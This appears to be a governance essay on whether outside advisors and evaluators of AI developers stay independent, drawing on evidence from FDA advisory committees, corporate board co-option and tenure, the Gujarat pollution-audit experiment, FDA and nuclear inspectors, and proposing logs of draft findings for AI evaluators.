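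The advisory committee stayed independent, but the FDA approved aducanumab against its advice. The committee's members met rarely, had no stake in the earlier work and voted in public. But this distance also meant that they depended on a briefing document Biogen had helped write, and that their review was over before the FDA changed its reasoning. A rule requiring the FDA to return to the committee before approving a drug on new grounds would have helped more than extra meetings with Biogen's critics. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, later refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

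### What AI developers could copy

The table compares the three kinds of advisory body on four features that might help outside advisors to AI developers.

| | Data monitoring committee | NASA's panel | FDA advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this trial continue? | Is NASA managing its risks? | Does the evidence support this drug? |
| Data | A comparison that the sponsor cannot see | What NASA shares | Briefing papers from the company and the FDA |
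| Audience | The sponsor, and the FDA on safety matters | NASA and, since 2005, Congress by law | The FDA, in public |
| Power to stop | None | None | None |

None of these three bodies can stop anything by itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more powerful on paper, because it can halt a model's release. A data monitoring committee's advice matters because the committee answers a specific question using evidence the sponsor lacks, and because the FDA and the courts may act if the sponsor ignores the advice.

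A narrow question is the easiest feature of safety boards for AI evaluators to copy. Before testing a model, an evaluator and a developer could write a charter stating which result should delay its release. For instance, they could give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then measure how much further the first group gets with a dangerous task. The second group would be the control group that most AI evaluations lack. But VIGOR's committee also had a narrow question, and the danger appeared outside it. The charter would therefore need to let evaluators investigate problems it doesn't list, and bring in other experts when they do.

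It is much harder to give AI evaluators exclusive data. A drug company can wait years to learn whether its drug works, but an AI developer has to watch its model throughout training and can run nearly any test an evaluator can. Evaluators could keep their test questions secret and score the answers themselves, so that the developer could not prepare the model for the questions or revise the test after a bad result. But the developer could still replace the evaluators by running its own tests and publishing the results, which a drug company blinded to its trial data cannot do.

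Evaluators whose findings a developer can redact would benefit from a legal right to report to a legislature. Anthropic refused to give a parliamentary committee the evidence it had shown METR, and METR could not supply that evidence either. NASA's panel can warn Congress without NASA's permission. The panel's history suggests that someone other than the developer should also decide when advisors leave, and that legislators should have to reply to a serious warning by a set date, as Meta does with its Oversight Board.

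Giving evaluators their own power to stop a release would be the largest change, and the older bodies provide no evidence of how it would work. Developers might then share less, for the reasons given in models of friendly boards. In drug regulation, by contrast, the committee reads the data and makes a recommendation, while the FDA, which can halt the trial, stays in the background. An evaluator backed by a similar regulator could recommend a delay without having to win a confrontation with the developer alone.

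## Do company directors monitor less well the longer they serve?

Unlike NASA's safety panel and clinical data monitoring committees, company directors can dismiss the chief executive, cut their pay or vote down a takeover. Listed companies publish who sits on their boards and when each director joined, so economists can compare close and distant monitors at thousands of companies.

Boards tend to monitor less closely when directors have social ties to the chief executive or joined after the chief executive took office. Long service has a weaker and more mixed effect, and the results don't show that directors simply get worse with time. Companies seem to do best when their outside directors have served for about ten years on average.

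### What formal independence misses

The two main US stock exchanges drew up rules in 2002 that require most of a listed company's directors to be independent. Roughly, this means they don't work for the company and have no close family or large business ties to it.

Researchers have struggled to show that independent directors improve a company's performance. One reason may be that companies in trouble tend to add independent directors, which makes independence look less useful than it is. Another may be that the usual definition of independence ignores friendship. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, found that 87% of boards were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% were still independent once social ties counted too. Companies with boards that met the stricter definition paid their chief executives less, and tied their pay and jobs more closely to performance.

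Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, searched the biographies of 20,189 directors at 2,083 US companies between 2000 and 2007. They recorded a tie if a director and the chief executive had served at the same outside company, attended the same school at the same time, or been active in the same club or charity. Having more formally independent directors had no clear relationship with a company's market value. When Fracassi and Tate stopped counting directors with ties as independent, companies with more independent directors had modestly higher market values.

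They also looked at acquisitions, which chief executives often propose but boards must approve. Companies with many tied directors made more acquisitions. When these companies announced a large bid, their shareholders lost $473 million on average, compared with about $119 million at other companies. These figures come from share prices over three days, so they measure investors' reaction to a deal rather than its eventual results. The losses were concentrated at companies whose shareholders had few rights, which suggests that other checks can partly make up for a friendly board.

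Lee (2012) found that US companies with more ties made fewer acquisitions between 2000 and 2010, but investors again reacted worse to the deals they did make. The evidence that friendly boards approve worse deals is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they approve more deals.

Fracassi and Tate found that the 2002 rules did not noticeably reduce these ties. The rules may also have led some chief executives who lost friends on the board to look for allies among their managers. In *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, Kim and Lu (2016) found that chief executives had more ties to the company's other top managers after regulation made boards more independent, except where the chief executive had gained social ties to independent directors.

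### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a simpler measure, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They call these directors "co-opted" because the chief executive probably had a say in choosing them. Selznick instead used the word for outsiders whom an organisation takes in because they threaten it. Between 1996 and 2010, the average board in the S&P 1500, an index of US companies of all sizes, was 69% formally independent but 47% co-opted.

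The table shows what changed when co-option rose by one standard deviation, which is about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten.

| Outcome | Change with more co-option | Result in the 2002 rule-change test |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor returns and dismissal of the chief executive | Almost two-thirds weaker | Same direction, but less certain |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Same direction, and clear |
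| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, but possibly by chance | No clear effect |
| Spending on buildings, equipment and similar assets | 3% higher | No clear effect |

The last column comes from a test that used the stock exchanges' rules. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to get one, and they did so by adding directors. The new directors all counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office when they joined. The rules therefore increased co-option for reasons largely unrelated to company performance. They may also have made some boards friendlier to the chief executive, although they were meant to do the opposite.

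The results on dismissal depend on a rough measure. Companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, though some must have left by choice.

Formally independent directors who had joined under the chief executive seemed to monitor no better than other co-opted directors. Monitoring was stronger when more of the independent directors had joined before the chief executive. This is slightly surprising, because those directors had usually hired the chief executive, and research on auditors' unconscious bias would suggest that people defend their own earlier decisions. Owing a board seat to the chief executive may weaken a director's judgement more than having hired the chief executive does.

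Coles and colleagues also tested length of service separately and found that directors' average tenure had no detectable effect on dismissals, investment or the link between pay and performance. Chief executives were paid less where directors had served longer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if long service alone made directors lenient.

Later work has linked co-option to other decisions that protect managers. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt rules for taking back executives' pay, especially when a company was more likely to need them. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* argues that managers who worry less about losing their jobs are more willing to innovate. According to *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, even a weak link between pay and performance could be a sensible way to encourage risky new work.

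### When closeness helps

The theory of friendly boards holds that chief executives tell friendly directors more and get better advice in return. Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, tested this by measuring how share prices moved when companies announced takeover bids. Social ties between directors and the chief executive were associated with higher returns when the board's advice was potentially most valuable, but with lower returns when the chief executive most needed monitoring.

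An average across all companies can mislead, partly because a director's friendship with the chief executive may help the executive think through an unfamiliar deal but may also stop the director from voting against a bad one.

Outsiders also need to understand the company. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied companies that new regulations required to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company, but worsened where information was hard to get. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues explain that poorly informed directors may push a company down unprofitable paths.

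AI developers are probably among the hardest companies for outsiders to understand, because much of what matters about an unreleased model is secret, technical or known only to a few engineers. A new advisor, even a fully independent one, might spend a year asking for safeguards that don't address the main risk.

### A curve that peaks at about ten years

If directors learn about the company as they serve but also grow closer to its managers, a board might improve for some years and then get worse. In *Zombie board*, Huang and Hilary (2018) looked for this pattern at 2,222 US companies between 1998 and 2010. For each company and year, they compared the average tenure of the outside directors with Tobin's Q, the market value of the company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. The average tenure across the sample was 8.2 years.

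A straight-line regression can only find that value rises with tenure or falls with it. Huang and Hilary therefore added the square of tenure:

*Q* = *a* + *bT* + *cT*² + other factors

Here *T* is average tenure. The other factors include board size, the chief executive's age and the company's recent growth. The regression also controls for lasting differences between companies, so its estimates are based on how each company's value changes as its board's average tenure changes.

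If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, *Q* rises with tenure and then falls. One more year of tenure adds roughly *b* + 2*cT* to *Q*, so *Q* peaks when this equals zero, at *T* = −*b*/(2*c*). Huang and Hilary's reported effects imply that *b* is about 0.0277 and *c* about −0.00138, which puts the peak at 10 years. Another year adds about 0.014 to *Q* when average tenure is five years and subtracts about the same amount when it is 15.

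These effects are small. When average tenure rises from five years to seven, the predicted *Q* goes from 1.697 to 1.720, an increase of just over 1%. Value also hardly changes near the peak, between eight and 11 years.

A curve of this kind has to be symmetrical, even if the real relationship is not, so Huang and Hilary also compared boards in three groups. Companies whose directors had served less than eight years on average had a value 4.3% of a standard deviation lower than those with an average between eight and 11 years. Where the average was above 11 years, value was 9.7% of a standard deviation lower than in that middle group, so overly long tenure may reduce value more than overly short tenure.

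Long tenure usually went with a larger loss of value when the chief executive was powerful, for instance as a founder or board chair. Short tenure did more damage when outside analysts found a company hard to follow or forecast. Many AI developers are still run by their founders, and outsiders struggle to assess their work, so they might suffer more than most companies both from advisors who are too new and from advisors who have stayed too long.

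Huang and Hilary found similar curves for the quality of acquisitions, financial reports and decisions about pay. This supports their explanation that the board's work improves and then declines. But they measured the average tenure of whole boards, so the results cannot show that a particular director becomes a worse monitor in year 11. A board that averages ten years could consist of five newcomers and five people who have served for 20 years. In one set of tests, a long average tenure did less harm when the directors had joined at different times.

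### Boards choose their own members

The main weakness of this research is that tenure and friendship are not randomly assigned. A company that is doing badly may find it hard to recruit new directors, so the existing ones stay. Long tenure would then result from poor performance rather than cause it. A chief executive who performs well may also gain more influence over appointments.

Rule changes are useful evidence because they force many companies to act at the same time, whatever their performance. But only companies that had not already chosen independent boards had to change, and they may differ from the rest. Other reforms took effect in the same period.

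Sudden deaths offer a different test, because neither the director nor the company chose the date. Huang and Hilary found 151 sudden deaths of outside directors. When a long-serving director dies, the board's average tenure falls, which moves a board averaging 13 years towards ten but a board averaging seven further from it. Share prices rose by 1% on average when a death moved the board towards ten years, and fell by 1.4% when it moved the board away. Poor performance is unlikely to have caused this difference.

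Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, used directors' sudden deaths between 1994 and 2007 to estimate how much investors value them. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), 108 of the 229 directors who died were independent, and share prices fell by 0.85% on average after the independent directors' deaths. That was about $35 million for a typical company in the study. In an earlier version of the paper, Nguyen and Nielsen (2009) reported that prices fell less if the independent director had served for a long time or had joined under the current chief executive. Investors apparently still valued these directors, but less than other independent directors.

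*Do Investors Care About Director Tenure?* (2017) examined the sudden deaths of 274 outside directors and also found a curved relationship, here between how long a director had served and how highly investors valued them. Studying individual directors partly fills the gap left by averages, but share prices reflect only investors' opinions.

Fracassi and Tate combined director deaths with retirements at or after a company's mandatory retirement age. The departing director had a tie to the chief executive in 151 cases and no tie in 816. Company value rose about 7% more after a tied director left than after an untied one did. The result was statistically borderline, and directors old enough to retire may still choose when to leave. Only 17 of the tied directors had died, and the deaths alone were inconclusive.

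Knowing many influential people may make a director a better monitor, even if knowing the boss may have the opposite effect. *Powerful Independent Directors* found that share prices fell significantly after the sudden deaths of independent directors who were at the centre of large professional networks, but not after the deaths of other independent directors. The paper attributes this to well-connected directors having better information and more credibility when they challenge managers. Well-known evaluators might likewise find it easier than unknown ones to criticise a developer.

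### What a tenure limit would do

Several countries discourage long service. When Huang and Hilary published their paper, the UK's corporate governance code asked companies to explain why a director who had served for more than nine years still counted as independent. In France, directors stopped counting as independent after 12 years.

These limits cap how long each director can serve, whereas the ten-year peak is for the board's average tenure. If every outside director served exactly nine years and departures were evenly spread, the average would be about four and a half years, far below the peak. If Huang and Hilary's curve is right, a company whose average fell to that level from the sample's average of 8.2 years would lose about 2% of its value. The loss might be smaller in practice, since most of the rules they describe let a company keep a director if it gives a reason.

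A strict limit would also remove the directors who joined before the chief executive. Under a nine-year limit, none of them would remain once the chief executive had served nine years. Coles and colleagues' results suggest that this would weaken monitoring unless someone other than the chief executive chose the replacements. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that the number of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office, has already risen at US companies since 2002. It links them to takeover defences, which make it harder for a new owner to replace the managers.

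### What carries over to AI advisors

Directors have votes and legal duties, and shareholders can sue them for breaking those duties. Most people who advise or test AI developers have none of these. The main exceptions are OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of its nonprofit, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

This difference limits how far the findings about dismissal and pay apply to outside advisors. A well-being council can't dismiss a chief executive, however independent its members are, and it can't count on outlasting one. The directors who seem to monitor best were in place before the chief executive arrived. Twitter's safety council was also in place before Elon Musk arrived, but he dissolved it, which a chief executive can't do to a company's board.

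The evidence about appointments is more useful, though the date someone joined will often be uninformative. Founders run several of the leading AI developers, so almost all of their advisors joined after the chief executive. By Coles and colleagues' measure, the directors Anthropic's trust elected would count as co-opted, even though the trustees have the power to choose them. For AI advisors, it makes more sense to ask who selected them and who can renew their terms.

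Social ties also deserve more attention than most definitions of independence give them. A check of METR's finances alone, for example, would miss the friendships between its staff and employees of AI companies. If all evaluators disclosed such ties in a standard form, researchers could test whether closely connected evaluators reach milder conclusions, similar to what Fracassi and Tate did with boards and acquisitions.

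The ten-year peak should not become a target for how long AI advisors serve. Boards served shareholders best at that point, but shareholders can profit from a product that harms other people. A board that helped a developer release a dangerous but popular model sooner might look excellent by this measure. The peak would probably also come at a different time for AI advisors. An evaluator who works inside a developer every day should learn faster than a director who attends a few meetings a year, but may also make friends faster, and knowledge of last year's models soon goes out of date. Developers could still stagger their advisors' terms so that newcomers always serve beside people who know the company well.

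## Do auditors and inspectors grow lenient with repeated visits?

Auditors and inspectors are easier to judge than company directors, whom researchers have to assess by indirect signs such as share prices. Auditors and inspectors record findings that someone else can check by measuring the same thing. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in India that checked factory auditors' reports this way. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, many reports were false, even though a rule limited how long an audit firm could stay at one factory. Studies of monitors who return to the same place mostly find a smaller decline in quality, and financial auditors often do worse in their first years with a client than in later ones.

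### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. At most of these plants, managers choose and pay a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

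Auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped some measurements.

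Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for two years of new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
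3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These second measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did back-checks at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

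Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was about 59%.

Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at these plants met the limits, but the auditors' reports suggested that about 85% did. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five.

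About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

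The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be penalized if an auditor reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was ready to act on them. An honest report on an AI model may change much less if no regulator will act on it.

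### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, back-checks alone would do little, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. Random assignment without back-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes.

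Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the new rules, then jumped when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors probably became more honest at that point, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else could have changed too.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the experiment ruled out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. Because these firms could do honest work when it was profitable, their underreporting under the old system looks more like deliberate falsification than the unconscious bias that psychologists suspect in American auditors. A bonus for accuracy might do less against a bias that people cannot see in themselves.

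The old three-year limit shows why rotation alone may not keep monitors honest. Auditors who had to leave one plant still needed other plants to hire them. Managers at those plants would prefer auditors known to be lenient, so auditors still had a reason to be lenient.

India has since adopted one part of the reform nationally. Rules in force since August 2025 assign environmental auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report normally prevails. This lets the government correct a lenient auditor, but a strict auditor can also be overruled by a lenient officer.

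### Factory auditors who come back

To isolate the effect of repeated visits, researchers need to compare new and returning auditors who work under the same rules. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) did this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, using 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for foreign brands that bought the factories' clothes, toys and other goods.

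When an audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. This estimate compares each factory with itself over time and adjusts for the fact that later audits find fewer violations whoever carries them out, perhaps because factories fix what earlier audits exposed. A factory's fourth audit found nearly three fewer violations than its first, so simply comparing early and late visits would have greatly exaggerated the auditors' leniency.

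The auditing company assigned its staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, not at random. Those criteria probably had little to do with how well a factory treated its workers. The data also cannot show why returning auditors reported fewer problems. They may have grown friendly with the managers, or they may have looked for the same problems as last time and missed new ones. A factory might also have fixed what a particular auditor cared about.

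Unlike familiarity with a factory, experience on the job was associated with finding more violations, though the gain shrank over time. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with finding 0.14 more violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of sending back a familiar auditor. Where new auditors are scarce, training may be a better option than rotation. Several managers of auditing firms also told Short and colleagues that returning auditors can work faster because they know the site and its staff.

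### Inspectors and product recalls

A falling number of violations may mean that an inspector has become lenient or that a plant has improved. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, therefore compared FDA inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that recalls are a more objective measure than violations "because that's hard to manipulate".

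INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) describes a study of 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants and 2,863 recalls over seven years. Inspection results were a good guide to the risk of later recalls when the inspector was new to the plant, but a much poorer one when the same inspector returned. Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that the risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the inspection result. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk was 57% higher after an inspector's third visit.

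These effects are large, and the loss of predictive power is what we would expect if inspectors had stopped looking carefully. But the 57% figure is probably based on few cases. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 1,285 second visits by the same inspector but only 285 third or later visits, about 6% of all inspections. The FDA may also have sent inspectors back to plants already known to have problems, which would lead to more recalls even if the inspectors had not grown complacent.

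Ball and his co-authors estimated that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total. They projected this from past inspections, since the FDA had not tested rotation in an experiment. Fewer recalls would not necessarily mean safer devices, because a company can also avoid a recall by leaving a faulty product on the market.

### Rotation in the laboratory

Economists can randomise relationships in a laboratory even when a regulator will not do so in the field. In 1998, the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in posts at risk of corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea on students in Bonn, using instructions that never mentioned bribery.

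In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could send up to nine points to another playing an official. If the official accepted, he or she received triple the amount sent. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 points, and a harmful one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three points from each of the 16 other players. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

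Suppose the firm sends six points and pays the two-point fee for making an offer. If the official makes the harmful decision in return, they each end up with 48 points, 12 more than if both had been honest. The other players lose 48 points between them. But the official would end up with 54 points by taking the bribe and then deciding honestly, so a firm that will not meet the official again has little reason to expect anything for its bribe.

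In an earlier experiment with the same game, students stayed in fixed pairs, and officials made the harmful decision in 43.3% of rounds. When Abbink gave everyone a randomly chosen partner each round, the rate fell to 14.3%. The average bribe fell by 44%, and officials who received bribes became less likely to return the favour. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), the published version of Abbink's study, also concludes that rotation significantly reduces bribery.

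A later experiment, *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), found a somewhat different pattern among officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer bribes and make fewer harmful decisions.

These games support the theory that corrupt bargains depend on the two sides meeting again. They are a poor test of whether rotation does more good than harm, because bribery is the only thing a long relationship can produce in Abbink's game. Officials do not learn the job, and firms have no problems to confess to an official they trust, so the game cannot show the loss of useful cooperation that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. Abbink acknowledges that real agencies would have to weigh the benefits of rotation against the cost of training people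 for new posts.

### Financial auditors need time to learn

A company's accounts are much harder to check than its pollution. An engineer with the right equipment can measure a chimney's smoke correctly on the first day, but a new financial auditor does not yet know where a client's accounts are likely to go wrong. Until the auditor learns this, they rely more on what managers choose to explain.

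*Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared US companies by how long they had kept the same audit firm. The study looked at accruals, the income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands. Accruals require judgement, so managers can use them to make profits look better. Financial reports were less reliable when the audit firm had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. The study found no evidence that reports became less reliable after nine years or more.

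Companies that have recently changed auditors may be unusual, though. Some are in trouble, and others have dismissed an auditor for being too strict. Poor accounts in an auditor's early years could then reflect the kind of company that changes auditors, rather than the new auditor's ignorance of the company.

Compulsory rotation reduces this problem because companies must change auditors on a schedule, whether or not they are happy with them. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, and for many years the limit was three terms of three years each. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that reported profits were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later. In their first year, new audit firms worked about 17% more hours than normal and charged 16% less, but they more than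 recovered the discount afterwards.

Another Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), also found that auditors were stricter late in the relationship, insisting on more cautious accounts in the last of their three terms. This may be because the audit firm knew the client best by then, or because the client could not reappoint the firm after that term, so the firm had less to lose by being strict.

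The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2002, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt it. American rules instead require the partner who leads an audit to step aside after five years. The firm can stay, keeping its records and much of its team, while a new partner reviews the old judgements.

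### Nuclear inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also rotates individual inspectors while keeping a continuous presence. It stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. They have an office there and can enter the control room, watch repairs and read the plant's records without an appointment. This is close to the "employee-like access" that AI developers have promised evaluators, except that a plant owner cannot withdraw it.

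Resident inspectors may come to know a plant's staff very well, so the NRC has long limited their time at one site, most recently to seven years. It can stagger their replacements so that a newcomer works beside someone who knows the plant. Specialists from its regional offices also visit, giving the agency a second opinion from people who do not work there every day.

The seven-year limit is a judgement about how to balance knowledge and familiarity, not the result of an experiment. Years on site also don't guarantee that inspectors will notice a danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were at the plant.

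The clearest sign of leniency in that case came from the resident inspectors' superiors. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency did this largely to reduce the owner's financial losses, though the agency's chairman disputed the finding. Moving the resident inspectors more often would not have changed the decision.

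### Repetition, payment and choice

People who distrust a long relationship between a monitor and a company may object that the same monitor keeps coming back, that the company pays for the work, or that the company chooses who does it. These arrangements often occur together but don't have to.

| Monitor | Does the same one return? | Does the monitored body pay? | Does the monitored body choose? |
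|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | For up to three years in a row | Yes | Yes |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Only by chance | No | No |
| Supplier factory auditors | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| FDA device inspectors | Sometimes | Not for each routine visit | No |
| Financial auditors | Usually, for years | Yes | Yes |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | Yes, for a limited time | Yes, through compulsory fees | No |
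| METR at Anthropic | Yes | No, but it supplies free use of its models | Yes |

The factory audits give the best separate estimates of the effects of repetition and payment. Returning auditors reported 4% fewer violations. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer, or 5.9 instead of 6.5. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories that paid could not have shopped for a lenient auditor. Payment therefore seems to matter even when the factory doesn't choose its auditor, and somewhat more than repetition does.

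No study here isolates choice in the same way. Plants in Gujarat could choose their own auditors, and the false reports there were far more serious than anything Short and colleagues attribute to payment alone. But Gujarat also differed in its prices, supervision and kind of work. The strictness of Italian auditors in their final terms also suggests that choice matters, but those auditors also had the most experience of their clients. Choice is probably the most dangerous of the three, though the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence about repetition.

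METR has done more to address the problem of developers paying their evaluators than the problem of developers choosing them. If it sent different staff to Anthropic each year, Anthropic would still decide whether to invite METR back. Some proposals for pooled payment would allow someone other than the developer to appoint an evaluator for several years. The evaluator would then have time to learn how the company works without having to please it.

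Back-checks would help under any of these arrangements, because they test whether the report is accurate. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on an unreleased model, without saying in advance which ones. In Gujarat the regulator could get the colleges into the plants to do back-checks, but a second AI evaluator would need the developer's permission unless a law or contract already guaranteed access.

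## Which signs separate accountability from capture?

When an evaluator works with the same developer for years and never publishes a serious criticism, outsiders cannot tell why. The developer may have fixed every problem the evaluator raised in private, which would be a success for accountability. Or the evaluator may have stopped looking for problems, or agreed to keep quiet about them.

### What five quiet reviews prove

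Suppose an evaluator has reviewed a developer's models five times and never published an adverse finding. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an independent evaluator would publish one in 40% of reviews and a captured evaluator in only 5%. The chance of five reviews without an adverse finding is then 0.60⁵, or about 8%, for an independent evaluator and 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for a captured one. The record is therefore evidence of capture, because a captured evaluator is about 10 times as likely to produce it.

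Now suppose the developer usually fixes problems before the report comes out, so an independent evaluator publishes an adverse finding in only 10% of reviews. The ratio falls to (0.95/0.90)⁵, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who started with a 20% estimate of capture should raise it to about 71% in the first case, but only to about 25% in this one.

A count of published criticisms is hard to interpret unless readers know how many problems the developer fixed before publication. The evaluator could show this in a public log of draft findings, recording when it raised each problem, how serious it was, what the developer did and who checked the fix.

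| What readers can see | Independent evaluator reports a problem | Captured evaluator reports a problem | Odds of capture to independence after five reviews without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reports, if the developer fixes little in advance | 40% of reviews | 5% of reviews | 10 to 1 |
| Final reports, if the developer fixes most problems in advance | 10% | 5% | 1.3 to 1 |
| A log of draft findings, however many the developer fixes | 40% | 5% | 10 to 1 |

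These odds assume that the reader initially thought capture and independence equally likely. A log could also be evidence of independence. If it listed draft findings in two of the five reviews, the odds would be about 16 to 1 in favour of independence, even if the developer had fixed both problems and the final reports contained no criticism.

METR did something similar in May 2026, when it reviewed an Anthropic report as originally written and again with the changes it expected. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that evaluators inside developers publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators could include a log in each report.

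A log would have weaknesses too. An evaluator could mention an embarrassing problem by phone and never write it down, or fill the log with trivial findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that fear of bad press could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions, and a public log might lead them to soften their drafts as well. The log would also be empty if the models had no serious problems. Five reviews by the same people share the same mistakes, so they would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

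Eight other signs can help fill these gaps. Three are about how the developer responds to advice, two about whether the advisor's work has changed, and three about who has power over the advisor.

### How the developer responds

The most direct sign of accountability is that a developer gives something up to make a change after unwelcome advice. Researchers can measure this by listing an advisor's serious findings and recording what the developer changed, how soon, and what it gave up.

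In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper and three co-authors tried to answer part of this question by checking whether companies responded publicly to outside evaluations. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and judged that 179 described a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

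The share of findings that led to a fix could be well above 14%, because the study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific remedy and linked it to the finding. If a company quietly fixed a fault, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, it counted as not having responded. The study is better evidence that companies rarely let outsiders check whether they have acted than that they ignore findings.

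This sign can also make a developer look more responsive than it is, because a change that follows advice may have other causes, as OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode did.

A developer can reject advice and still be accountable if it publishes its reasons. Outsiders could count how many rejected recommendations get a public reply by a set date, then check whether each reply addresses the advisor's argument. A useful reply includes a claim that could turn out to be wrong, such as an error rate or a cost estimate. Meta's Oversight Board publishes enough for outsiders to try this, but a simple count would include Meta's reply that it was "assessing feasibility", which it left unchanged for a year. Checking the replies has limits too, because a company can give persuasive reasons for a bad decision.

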